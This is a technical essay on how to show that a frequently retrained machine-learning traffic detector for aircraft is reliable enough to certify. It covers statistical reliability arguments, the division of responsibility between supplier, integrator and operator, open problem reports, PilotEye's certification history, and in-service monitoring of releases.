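For the strictest aviation target, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same rule requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take the example fleet 30,000 years. In 1993 two papers argued that nobody could demonstrate such low rates by testing, and that the known ways around the problem did not work.

One shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the times between failures as engineers correct the faults they find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why finding and correcting faults becomes steadily less productive. In tests of a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so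 later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the software less.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. This is enough only if the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at very low failure rates.

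Littlewood and Strigini also defend the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail. They think it unreasonable to exempt software from a numerical target when other risks have one.

A bad correction can make software worse by any amount, and so can retraining a model. A good record from before either change therefore gives no firm limit on the failure rate after it. This matters most when releases are frequent, because engineers can regain confidence in the software only by running the changed version for a long time.

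The target in the running example is ten thousand times looser than 10⁻⁹. A supplier might demonstrate it by leaving one release unchanged for three years, but can't do so if it replaces the release every quarter. A partner in the commuter market, where the limit is 10⁻⁷, would need 30 million flight hours however rarely the software changed.

### Starting from a modest belief

The 3/T rule uses only the flight record, but nobody installs a detector without some reason to think it safe. Bayesian inference expresses such reasons as a prior, a set of starting probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates them as flight hours accumulate. The prior is hard to choose. An engineer may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁷", but not a complete probability curve over every possible rate, and the shape of that curve can determine the result.

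Conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), requires only a statement of prior belief that the engineer can defend. The result is the least favourable one given by any prior that fits the statement.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, restate the theorem for a single system. It applies to a series of demands, such as miles driven, and assumes that failures on different demands are independent and equally probable. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than the developer's goal, ε, and wants to know whether it meets a looser requirement, p. After n demands without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is

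C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, all the doubt falls on failure rates just above p. A system with such a rate is only just unacceptable, so a run without failures does little to rule it out.

If assessors are already 90% confident that a self-driving car meets a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per mile, the car needs 75.5 million failure-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per mile. The 3/T rule would require 300 million miles.

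If each flight hour counts as one demand on the detector, a partner who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ needs about 75,500 failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the detector meets the 10⁻⁵ target. That is a quarter of the original figure but still slightly more than the hours flown with three releases. The hours flown with one release raise the partner's confidence in the target only from 90% to 92%.

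Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior, so doubt about the prior matters a great deal. In an example from Strigini (2025), a developer is 90% sure that a system's failure probability is 10⁻⁷, but it might be 10⁻² if that belief is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an assessment before operation can be. A test set of 10,000 encounters provides almost no direct evidence about a rate of 10⁻⁷, so the partner would have to justify its 90% confidence using the tracker, the monitor and the rarity of collision courses.

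### Building confidence in stages

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider how likely a system is to get through a limited further period without a mishap. With this approach, a partner does not have to prove on the first day that a detector will be safe for its whole life.

They assume that neither the system nor its use changes, that it has had no mishap so far, and that it has a probability P of containing no fault that could cause one. Let k be the length of the future period divided by the length of past operation. The guaranteed confidence in a mishap-free period is the smallest value, for x between 0 and 1, of

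[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

where x is the probability that a faulty system would have survived until now. Only P and k affect the result. If P is 0.92, past operation supports 95% confidence over a period five times as long. For a period of equal length, 0.82 is enough. For one a hundred times as long, P itself has to be about 0.95, so past operation contributes almost nothing.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had applied the same reasoning to airliners. By its estimate, an aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type may make 100 million or more flights in its lifetime. The test flights can't support a prediction for the type's whole lifetime, but they may support one for the few aircraft that fly in the first six months. The flights in those months then support a prediction for a larger fleet over the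 next six.

Suppose the partners in the running example first install a release on 20 aircraft for a month, which gives 833 hours. If P is 0.92 and nothing goes wrong, they can be 95% confident about the next 4,170 hours, which the whole fleet flies in about two weeks. The total is then 5,000 hours, which supports a further 25,000, enough to last until the next release.

This looks very favourable, but a neural network that detects aircraft probably has some dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues allow for such systems by accepting a failure rate too low to matter over the period. For 25,000 hours, that rate is around 10⁻⁷, so the partner needs 92% confidence in a rate a hundred times lower than its target.

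A single hazardous failure also invalidates the argument. This would happen often, since even a detector that exactly meets the target has a 22% chance of such a failure during each release. Other forms of the method allow for failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate how many further successful cases are needed after a failure to restore the earlier confidence. When the failure follows a very long clean record, that number approaches the reciprocal of the error rate the developer aimed for. If that goal is 10⁻⁵ and each hour counts as one case, the fleet must fly about 100,000 more hours without a failure, or four releases.

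### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The staged argument can work within a release, but it must start again with the next one. To carry confidence over to the new release, the partner needs a reason to think it is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how much confidence that belief justifies when a new system takes over the same job in the same conditions, as when a nuclear plant replaces its emergency shutdown system.

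The assessor makes two statements. The old system meets a failure probability of p_A, with doubt α, and the new system is no worse than the old one, with confidence c. If both statements are true, the new system meets p_A as well. In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so

P(both statements are true) ≥ c − α

From this, Littlewood and colleagues derive a limit on the new system's expected failure probability. Before it has handled any demands, the limit is

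1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A)

With p_A = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is 0.11, because the worst case includes an 11% chance that the new system always fails. A thousand demands without a failure lower the limit to 0.00104. Further successes cannot lower it below 0.001, because the assessor never said that either system might be better than that. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being free of faults, 10,000 successful demands lower the limit to 0.000037.

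The first inequality extends easily to a series of releases. Suppose the first release meets its target with probability 0.95, and each successor is no worse than the one before with probability 0.9. Each replacement then adds up to 0.1 of doubt:

guaranteed confidence after m replacements = 0.95 − 0.1m

| Replacements | Each no worse with probability 0.90 | Each no worse with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
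| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 4 (one year) | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 11 (the twelfth release) | none | 0.84 |

These are minimum values that exclude the hours flown by the new releases. If the chances were independent, the figure after four replacements at 0.9 would be 0.62 instead of 0.55. A worse release may also still meet the target if the first one beat it by a wide enough margin. Suppose the first release is ten times better than the target with probability 0.95, and each successor is at most 1.5 times as bad as its predecessor with probability 0.99. After four replacements, the rate has risen at most about fivefold, and the confidence that the release meets the target is still at least 0.91. By the sixth, the permitted increase exceeds tenfold, so these assumptions no longer guarantee any confidence that the target is met.

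### Where the confidence in "no worse" comes from

Regulators already rely informally on the belief that a changed system is at least as safe as the old one, as in the FDA's test of substantial equivalence and the French railway law that requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall. But Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has put a number on this belief. For an ordinary bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers improve software more often than they make it worse. At 0.5, the guaranteed confidence in the example falls to 0.45 after one replacement and disappears after the second.

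Some changes justify much more credit for earlier hours. Salako and colleagues point out that if engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, the new version should fail only in cases where the old one failed too. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a retrained model can fail in cases the old one handled correctly. Comparing the two models on test encounters gives better support for crediting earlier hours, but it counts missed aircraft rather than hazardous failures, and a release could miss fewer aircraft in total while missing more of those on a collision course.

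Salako and colleagues also derive how much the old system's failure-free record adds once the new system has its own. The table shows the results of one of their formulas for the detector. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that each release achieves 10⁻⁷, 95% confidence that the new release is no worse than the old one, and 25,000 failure-free hours with the new release.

| Failure-free hours with the previous release | Guaranteed confidence that the new one meets 10⁻⁵ |
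|---|---|
| Not used | 92.0% |
| 25,000 | 92.4% |
| 75,000 | 93.6% |
| 300,000 | 95.3% |

A quarter's flying with the old release adds less than half a percentage point to the guaranteed confidence in the new one. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new release is no worse than the old, no number of old hours adds anything. Even at 95%, successful hours beyond about 460,000 lower the guaranteed confidence in the new release, because the assessor has not ruled out that an excellent old release has a poor successor.

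Adding all the hours together can be too optimistic, even if the partner is certain that no release was worse than the one before. Bishop and colleagues suggest that it would err only towards pessimism. That is true on the day of the replacement, but the 2020 paper shows that it can fail once the new system builds up its own record. In one of its examples, the old system has an expected failure probability of about 0.001, and the new one, which is certainly no worse, handles 100,000 demands without failure. An assessor who starts from the old system's probabilities and updates them gets 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. The worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

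### What breaks the carry-over

All these calculations assume that past and future hours are comparable. IEC 61508 is stricter and accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues find this too strict, since a small change seldom makes a reliable system unreliable. However, a release can change the conditions in ways that make hours flown with earlier releases irrelevant.

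If the partner extends the ODD to dusk, it has no hours flown at dusk, and even a perfect daylight record does not help. Hours flown with an old camera also help little once it is replaced. The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed because of similar reliance on an earlier record. Its engineers reused an inertial platform that had worked on Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

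The safety record can change because pilots behave differently, even if the aircraft stays the same. Suppose the partner counts near misses, and pilots at first see 90% of the aircraft that the detector misses. If they come to trust the display and see only 80%, near misses double with the same software. Counting the early hours, when pilots were more watchful, therefore makes later releases look safer than they are.

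Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter safety. With four releases a year, each release flies for roughly one season, so the previous release's hours nearly always come from different light and weather.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) address this case for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic with the same software. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off. The 2021 formula gives lower confidence for the same inputs, but under it the winter scenarios replace a similar number of summer ones, about 160. Moving from summer to winter would be harder to justify, because the argument depends on the new conditions being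 no worse. They leave software updates to future work, so the method does not yet cover a new release in a new season.

Others doubt that one failure probability can describe such a system. Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises predictions from road driving that rely on one. Herd and colleagues propose separate records for each situation, so a partner could carry over hours driven in clear daylight to the next release but start again for snow.

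Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious calculation can produce dangerously optimistic claims when a log counts failures without recording their type. The detector's log would have to distinguish false targets from missed aircraft and record the release number and conditions for each failure.

With such a log, a partner can also separate failures caused by the model's learned parameters from failures in the parts around it, such as a loose connector or an overheating computer. If the hardware stays the same and the new model puts no extra load on it, all 300,000 hours from twelve releases count as evidence of those parts' reliability.

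## What partners must be told about a release, and who answers for it

Telling a model failure from a loose connector requires knowing which release was running, how the camera sat in its mount and what the aircraft was flying over. No single company knows all of this. The supplier knows the model, the integrator knows the installation, and the operator knows the flights.

In the safety case example, the supplier's tests showed that the model missed far more aircraft over snow than elsewhere. The limit on the overall miss rate comes from the integrator's safety assessment, and only the operator knows how often its aircraft fly over snow. An operator that is told only the overall miss rate has no reason to consult anyone before moving ten aircraft to a mountain base. All four views assume that whoever makes the safety argument has all these facts.

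### Who holds the approval

The integrator usually holds the design approval, so the authority turns to the integrator when something goes wrong. A contract can make the supplier pay for a mistake, but it can't transfer the approval holder's duties under Part 21 to a company that has no approval.

The holder can't carry out those duties without the supplier's help. In Europe, the holder has 72 hours to report an unsafe condition, counted from when it recognises that one may exist. If the supplier finds a dangerous regression and spends three weeks confirming it before telling anyone, the integrator misses no deadline, but the fleet in the running example flies about 5,800 hours with the fault. The contract therefore needs its own deadline for the supplier to report a problem, starting at the first credible sign of danger.

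*Final Policy*, a document on certifying Honeywell's Epic avionics system, shows how companies can divide the work. Suppliers of Epic applications provide verification data for their own modules. The applicant for the aircraft approval assesses the safety of its configuration and makes sure that the components meet the assurance levels required by that assessment. Under the same division, the detector's supplier must give each partner the test results and the evidence for DAL C, and the partner decides whether a two-second delay is acceptable in its cockpit.

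The operator has to keep flights within the ODD, load the right release, keep the camera clean and aligned, and tell pilots about known weaknesses. It also has to report faults and warn the integrator when its use of the aircraft changes.

Approval holders sometimes disappear. The FAA's *Request for Information on Current Type Certificate (TC) Holders* includes a July 2026 notice about a supplemental type certificate that the agency will consider abandoned if nobody replies by January. The law allows the FAA to release its engineering files for type certificates it finds abandoned. Drawings may be enough to keep a conventional part in service, but nobody can retrain a model without the images, labels and training software, which the FAA's files are unlikely to contain. An integrator could ask its supplier to deposit this training material with a third party.

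### What should travel with a release

| Item | Content for the traffic detector | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration index and checksums | Version of every file, including the model before and after conversion, with a checksum for each | The integrator tests one model and installs another |
| ODD | The detailed version against which the supplier tested this release | The operator flies in conditions that the supplier never tested |
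| Camera and mounting | Lens, sensor, exposure settings, window, alignment and vibration limits | The model receives images unlike those in the test set |
| Measured performance | Miss and false-alert rates by condition, the number of independent encounters behind each, and how well confidence values match accuracy | The integrator sets the tracker's thresholds wrongly, or trusts a rate based on 30 encounters |
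| Known problems | Open problem reports | Nobody limits the use of the detector or warns the pilots |
| Changes | New data, labels, code and tools, with corrected and new misses | The integrator can't decide what to test again |
| Rollback conditions | Earlier releases that still work with the present camera, tracker and display | The operator goes back to a release that no longer suits the aircraft |

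A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. Two releases of a model can have the same file size and structure and differ only in their parameter values, so a mechanic needs the version number and checksum to tell them apart.

The camera layout of Avidyne's PilotEye shows why the mounting needs to be specified. According to Aerospace Testing International, the forward camera covers 60 degrees and each of the two side cameras covers 80, for a total of 220 degrees. On those figures, the three views meet without overlapping. If a mechanic installs one side camera 3 degrees too far back, a gap opens that is about 170 metres wide at two miles, the range at which PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172. Two aircraft on a steady collision course stay at the same bearing from each other, so the other aircraft could remain in the gap until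 impact. The supplier's test score would not reveal the gap, because the supplier calculates it from images that contain the target.

Some customers want to use cameras they already have, and Alarie told Sampson that business jet companies had asked about this (*Sylvain Alarie, vice president of engineering, Daedalean*). Daedalean runs its software with the customer's camera for a while to find out how large the gap is and how much work adapting would take.

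### Open problem reports

Aviation companies may deliver software with known faults if they document them. An open problem report is one that the company has not closed by the time the authority grants approval. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), or AC 20-189, covers systems that could contribute to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure. The FAA harmonised its technical content with EASA's AMC 20-189. Companies sort reports into at least four classes, illustrated here with invented problems in the detector:

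- Significant: the problem could lead to a failure condition that is major or worse, or affect compliance with operating rules. For example, the model often misses dark helicopters over forest.
- Functional: the problem affects what the equipment does, but less seriously. The display shows a glider with the symbol for a small aeroplane.
- Process: someone departed from the planned process in a way that cannot affect safety or function. An engineer ran a test before a colleague had signed the procedure.
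- Life cycle data: a document is wrong, such as a design description that gives a file its old name.

The company must resolve a significant problem before approval unless it can show that the effect on safety is acceptable, for instance because a measure elsewhere in the aircraft mitigates it.

The right class can depend on the installation. A model that mistakes traffic cones for helicopters causes no trouble for a partner that suppresses all output below 300 feet, but another partner may sell to helicopter operators who want to see traffic all the way down to landing. If the class could be either functional or significant depending on the installation, the FAA tells the supplier to choose significant. The first partner can choose a lower class for its own aircraft and document the 300-foot limit as the reason. The supplier may take that limit into account only if it has validated the limit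 with the partner.

Learned models fit this system less well than conventional code. The FAA expects the company to determine the underlying technical cause of significant and functional problems. An engineer can trace a fault in the tracker to a line of code, but "too few images of dark aircraft over forest" is only a theory about the missed helicopters until the supplier adds such images and retrains the model. The conditions that cause the misses are also uncertain, since a dozen misses over pine forest in December might be due to the trees, the season or the low light.

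It is also unclear which misses need a report. A detector allowed to miss 2% of aircraft can miss 200 in 10,000 encounters and still meet its requirement. Any one miss may be unremarkable, but a cluster can reveal a fault. The supplier and its partners should agree in advance what counts as a cluster, such as a miss rate in one condition that is twice the average.

Retraining can bring back a mistake that an earlier release had corrected, so the supplier should keep the images from each closed report and run every new model on them.

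The FAA asks companies to share information about problems that may affect other products developed within the same organisation. The detector's three partners are separate companies and may be competitors, so if one of them discovers a weakness, the supplier needs permission in the contract to tell the other two.

### Reusing the supplier's evidence

When three partners install the same release, the authority could review the same evidence three times. The FAA described a similar problem with conventional software. Developers had no procedure for transferring accepted data from one company's project to another's, so they either resubmitted everything or traced it to an earlier approval and defended that approval each time. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) explains that an operating system could not get its own approval because the FAA's technical standard orders apply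 to avionics functions and the hardware that performs them.

The FAA's answer was AC 20-148, which it issued in 2004 and still lists as active. A developer prepares a separate set of evidence for its component. After the FAA has approved a first product that contains the component, it can issue an acceptance letter that states the component's limitations. Later integrators can use the unchanged component without another FAA review of that evidence, provided they stay within the limitations and no new safety or performance concern arises. They still have to show that the component works in their own system.

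The code that runs the network suits this arrangement because it can stay the same from one release to the next. A retrained model is a changed component, so the old letter would not cover it. The FAA would issue a new letter only after approving a product that contains the new model, and by then the next release might be ready. The circular could still save work when several partners install the same release, since the first would go through the full review and the others could reuse that review. But the FAA wrote the circular for conventional software and would have to decide whether evidence about training data fits it.

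The circular also lets an integrator take credit for the developer's work without seeing it. That protects the developer's secrets, but a partner that hasn't seen the miss rates for each condition can't judge whether the detector suits its customers' routes.

Suppliers to carmakers start from assumptions instead. In ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, a "safety element out of context" is a part a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down the safety requirements and surroundings it assumes, then develops the part to match them. The carmaker must check that each assumption holds in its vehicle. If one does not, the vehicle or the part has to change.

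This describes a frozen model well, because its ODD and camera tolerances are assumptions of the same kind. But the carmaker can check only the assumptions the supplier wrote down. A supplier that has always used one type of lens may not realise that its model depends on that type.

### PilotEye

PilotEye shows how a supplier and an integrator divided this work. Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021 and arranged for EASA to certify the system concurrently, according to AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022). According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, the application covered a long list of aircraft models. The mounting would therefore have to work on many airframes.

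Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne, as applicant for a DAL C system, supervised the project and was responsible for most of the hardware. Daedalean was responsible for the algorithms, the software and one programmable chip. It also handled compliance with the system-level safety standards, and one of its engineers analysed how the system could fail and how those failures would affect the aircraft. In the Epic arrangement, by contrast, the applicant performs the aircraft-level assessment. Giving this work to Daedalean makes sense because it understood the network best, but Avidyne would have had to answer for an assessment that relied heavily on its supplier's judgement.

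The authorities check such a project in four audits, which Alarie described to Sampson in June 2025. The first covers the plans, and the second covers the requirements and design. At the third, the company must show about 75% of the verification of the software, the hardware and the model. The fourth confirms that everything is complete. Alarie was talking mainly about the helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, and expected the third audit the following week, with the FAA and EASA attending together. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the PilotEye technology had passed two audits and that the third began in summer 2025.

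The expected date of certification kept slipping. It was 2022 in April 2021, according to AIN's *Avidyne Plans To Certify First AI Avionics in 2022* (2021), and had moved to 2023 by July 2022. In May 2023 Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, still hoped for certification that year but told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the date at risk. Daedalean later expected certification at the end of 2024 or early in 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. In August 2025 its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was aiming for the end of that year.

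In January 2026 the drone and missile maker Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of the supplier, Daedalean, for 180 million Swiss francs and put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. Destinus said work on civil aviation would continue. Its announcement calls Daedalean's technologies "certified" but names no certificate, and none appears to have been announced for PilotEye by early December 2026. It is also unclear who would hold a PilotEye certificate, because AOPA describes PilotEye as a Daedalean product that began as a joint development with Avidyne.

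Daedalean freezes its software and releases it several times a year, but Aerospace Testing International says these releases go to partners with evaluation kits. Frequent releases of a certified detector therefore remain untried. Alarie told Sampson that many commercial customers were interested but feared that EASA would block the project after they had started work on an installation.

### Several releases in service at once

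The running example has so far assumed that every aircraft receives a new release on the same day, but real owners may update at different times. For instance, Avidyne offered its conventional AviOS 10.3 software to existing owners as a free upgrade they could load in the field, according to FLYING's *Avidyne's AviOS10.3 Software for Inflight Displays Gains FAA Approval*.

If only one of the three partners installs a new release immediately, the release accumulates 8,333 flight hours in its first quarter instead of 25,000. In the table, partner A installs every release immediately, partner B waits a quarter, and partner C updates once a year.

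| Quarter | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release 5 | Release 4 | Release 5 |
| 2 | Release 6 | Release 5 | Release 5 |
| 3 | Release 7 | Release 6 | Release 5 |
| 4 | Release 8 | Release 7 | Release 5 |

Over the year, the fleet flies 50,000 hours with release 5 but only 8,333 with release 8, the newest. Most of the experience is therefore with a model that the supplier replaced months ago. The delay also limits the fleet's exposure to a bad release, which from the second quarter on reaches only a third of the fleet at first.

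When one of partner C's pilots reports in the fourth quarter that the software missed a glider, the supplier has to find out whether releases 7 and 8 would miss it too. Since the models are frozen, the supplier can run the recorded images through each of them. It can then tell partners A and B whether they have the same problem, if it knows which release each aircraft carries.

Partner C also needs a different list of changes, because it will go straight from release 5 to release 9, and a comparison of release 9 with release 8 doesn't cover that step. Small losses can add up over the releases in between, so the supplier should test releases 5 and 9 directly against each other and list anything release 5 detected that release 9 misses.

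A contract can limit the number of versions, for example by ending support for a release after a year. But partner C would have to pay for another approval and more testing on the supplier's timetable.

### Who may use the recordings

By May 2023 Daedalean had collected about 500 hours of video in rented aircraft, with 7,000 encounters and 1.2 million images, according to Aerospace Testing International. The fleet in the running example flies that many hours in less than two days. Its recordings would be valuable to the supplier, but operators have no obligation to give them away. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, Scerri (2025) asked whether Daedalean would use data collected by users to improve its system. Gouverneur replied that the company was "not there yet" but could consider it.

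Certified equipment can already send some data back. EASA has approved a Universal Avionics upgrade that wirelessly transfers aircraft data after a flight and can pass flight data to other companies' applications, according to AviationPros' *Universal Avionics Receives EASA Certification for Connected FMS Upgrade*. Images are much larger. A 12-megapixel camera taking six images a second produces about 260 gigabytes an hour uncompressed, at one byte per pixel. The partners therefore have to agree which clips to keep, such as the 20 seconds around each alert or pilot report, plus random samples that might contain aircraft the detector missed.

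The contract must also specify who may see the recordings, how long they may keep them and what they may use them for. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, allows a company that holds non-personal data from a connected product to use the data only under a contract with the product's user. The user of an aircraft would normally be its operator, so the operator could agree without asking its pilots.

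The European Cockpit Association's demand for collective consent would rule this out. A recording with a time and position can identify a flight, and the airline knows who flew it. Pilots may worry that their employer will use the recording to judge how well they keep a lookout, or that a supplier will profit from their work by using it to train an autonomous system. If they lose confidence, they may stop reporting missed aircraft. The FAA's *Order 8010.2A* (2024), on reporting faults in service, likewise treats trust as the basis for sharing safety data.

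A possible compromise is to ask pilots for two separate permissions, one to use recordings for investigating faults and comparing releases, with names and flight numbers removed, and another to use them for training. If pilots gave only the first, the supplier could still find out that its detector misses gliders over forest, but it would have to hire a glider and record its own images to correct the problem.

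## Whether field monitoring can find a worse release soon enough

Even if pilots allow recordings to be used only for investigating faults and comparing releases, those uses are enough for monitoring. Time limits monitoring more than these restrictions do. In the running example, each release flies for three months, so a fault that takes four months to show up will not be found until its release has been replaced, and the next release may have inherited it.

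### What EASA asks companies to record and measure

EASA's concept paper has two objectives for in-service monitoring. Under SA-02, the company identifies the data it must record in service. It should be able to use the data to detect incidents and gradual trends that reduce safety margins, and to check that its design assumptions still hold, especially those about the operational design domain (ODD). Under SA-03, the company defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance.

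For aircraft, EASA suggests handling SA-03 like a candidate certification maintenance requirement, which is a proposed check, repeated at fixed intervals, for failures that nobody would notice in normal flight. The comparison suits a traffic detector because one that has stopped detecting gliders shows the same empty display as a working one with no gliders nearby.

Under related objectives, the recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and contain enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. The company also needs timely access to the data and the tools to read them. Routine monitoring doesn't need a crash-protected recorder, so a removable memory card would do.

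EASA leaves the numbers to the company. A partner's plan for the detector might include these:

| Measurement | Expected | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed aircraft, among those that broadcast their position | 27 | 38 | Week |
| Late detections, where the detector first shows an aircraft less than 15 seconds before it passes close by | 25 | 34 | Release |
| Share of encounters over snow, for each operator | 10% | 20% | Month |
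| Misses reported by pilots | Varies | Investigate each one | Continuous |

EASA told Halldale that the proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 would require organisations to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The details may still change, since EASA was taking comments on the next issue of the concept paper until August 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they would detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or left to developers and operators.

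### From the aircraft to a decision

One aircraft in the running example would produce 260 gigabytes of uncompressed images an hour, or about 32 terabytes during a release. The equipment could instead hold the last minute of images in memory, about 4 gigabytes, and save a 20-second clip when something triggers it. Useful triggers include a new track, a track that vanishes, a broadcast from an aircraft the camera hasn't found, and a button the pilot presses after seeing a missed aircraft. One clip per flight hour adds up to 180 gigabytes per aircraft in three months, which fits on a memory card.

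Getting the card to the supplier may take longer than any other step. If a mechanic collects it at an inspection every 100 flight hours, an aircraft that flies 500 hours a year yields data about every ten weeks, and the average clip waits five weeks. Copying and sorting would take another week, labelling and analysis two, and agreeing what to do one. The total is nine weeks, in which the fleet flies about 17,300 hours. If the aircraft also sent a short summary after each flight, with counts of tracks, mismatches and pilot reports, the partner could see a problem within days and ask for the clips it needs.

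Labelling limits what the supplier can learn from random samples. Saving a random 1% of all flying would give 45,000 clips per release. With one 20-second encounter per flight hour, only about 500 clips would show another aircraft, and the detector would have missed the aircraft in about ten of those. Someone would have to watch 250 hours of mostly empty sky to find those ten.

The analysts also have to distinguish a bad model from a bad installation. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a review of methods for checking data, warns that runtime monitoring may miss the original problem or detect only a downstream symptom. A fall in the number of tracks could come from a dirty window, a camera refitted at the wrong angle, less air traffic or the new release. If only one aircraft shows the fall, the cause is probably its camera.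 If every aircraft in a region shows it, whichever release they carry, the cause is more likely to be the surroundings. The supplier can compare releases in this way only while several are in service.

### Finding the aircraft that the detector missed

The detector's log doesn't record the aircraft it misses, so another source is needed to find them. The most productive source is a receiver for aircraft that broadcast their position. Some transponders send only an identity and an altitude, which isn't enough to find the aircraft in the image. If 70% of the aircraft the fleet meets broadcast their position, the receivers provide about 1,350 checked encounters a week without anyone labelling an image. The detector would miss about 27 of these at a miss rate of 2%, and about 54 at 4%. At the higher rate, the weekly count would exceed the threshold of 38 about 99% of the time.

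That is very fast, but it covers only aircraft with the right equipment. A release that became worse at detecting gliders without transponders would still pass the check every week. Some of the "misses" will also be aircraft behind cloud or outside the camera's view, and analysts have to remove these in the same way for each release.

Pilot reports reveal few of the model's failures to detect aircraft without transponders. Suppose the fleet meets 500 gliders without transponders during each release, and the old model missed 20 of them while the new one misses 40. If pilots notice and report a tenth of the misses, the number of reports rises from two to four on average. Four or more reports would arrive about one time in seven even if the new model were no worse than the old one.

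Replaying the same clips through the old release and the new one makes better use of the recordings, because it removes any effect of season or traffic. The result depends heavily on what caused the equipment to save the clips, however. Take the earlier test, in which the old release missed 100 of 10,000 aircraft and the new one missed 90:

| The equipment saves a clip when | Clips | Missed by the old release | Missed by the new release |
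|---|---|---|---|
| the old release detects an aircraft | 9,900 | 0 | 40 |
| the new release detects an aircraft | 9,910 | 50 | 0 |
| either release detects an aircraft | 9,950 | 50 | 40 |
| any aircraft is present | 10,000 | 100 | 90 |

Once the new release is in service, its detections trigger most of the clips. A supplier that replays only those clips will find 50 improvements and no regressions, however many there are.

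Running the candidate silently, in shadow mode, alongside the current release solves this problem if the aircraft saves a clip whenever the two disagree. This method still records nothing when both models miss another aircraft, but it correctly measures the difference between them before any pilot depends on the new one.

A silent trial takes longer when the difference between releases is smaller. If 20 aircraft carry the candidate for a month, they would encounter about 830 other aircraft. A candidate that misses twice as many as the current release, correcting 50 misses per 10,000 encounters and adding 150, would produce about four corrected misses and twelve new ones. That result would have roughly an even chance of being statistically significant. The 10% improvement in the table is much harder to confirm. Even if the whole fleet ran the candidate for three months, 125 corrected misses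 against 100 new ones would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A silent trial also requires running a second network on board, which roughly doubles the computing load unless that network processes only some of the images. The partner must show that the second network can't slow the working detector. The trial doesn't test how pilots will react to the new release. The supplier can keep to four releases a year by testing one candidate while its predecessor is in service, but each correction then reaches pilots three months later.

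### Shifts in the data, and accuracy without labels

Correct answers are often unavailable in service, so most monitoring of machine learning tracks the data instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works, 36 of them from outside the academic literature. It distinguishes data drift, also called distribution shift, from concept drift, where the correct output for a given input changes, and from label drift, where the mix of the model's predictions changes. Companies use data drift and label drift as stand-ins for accuracy.

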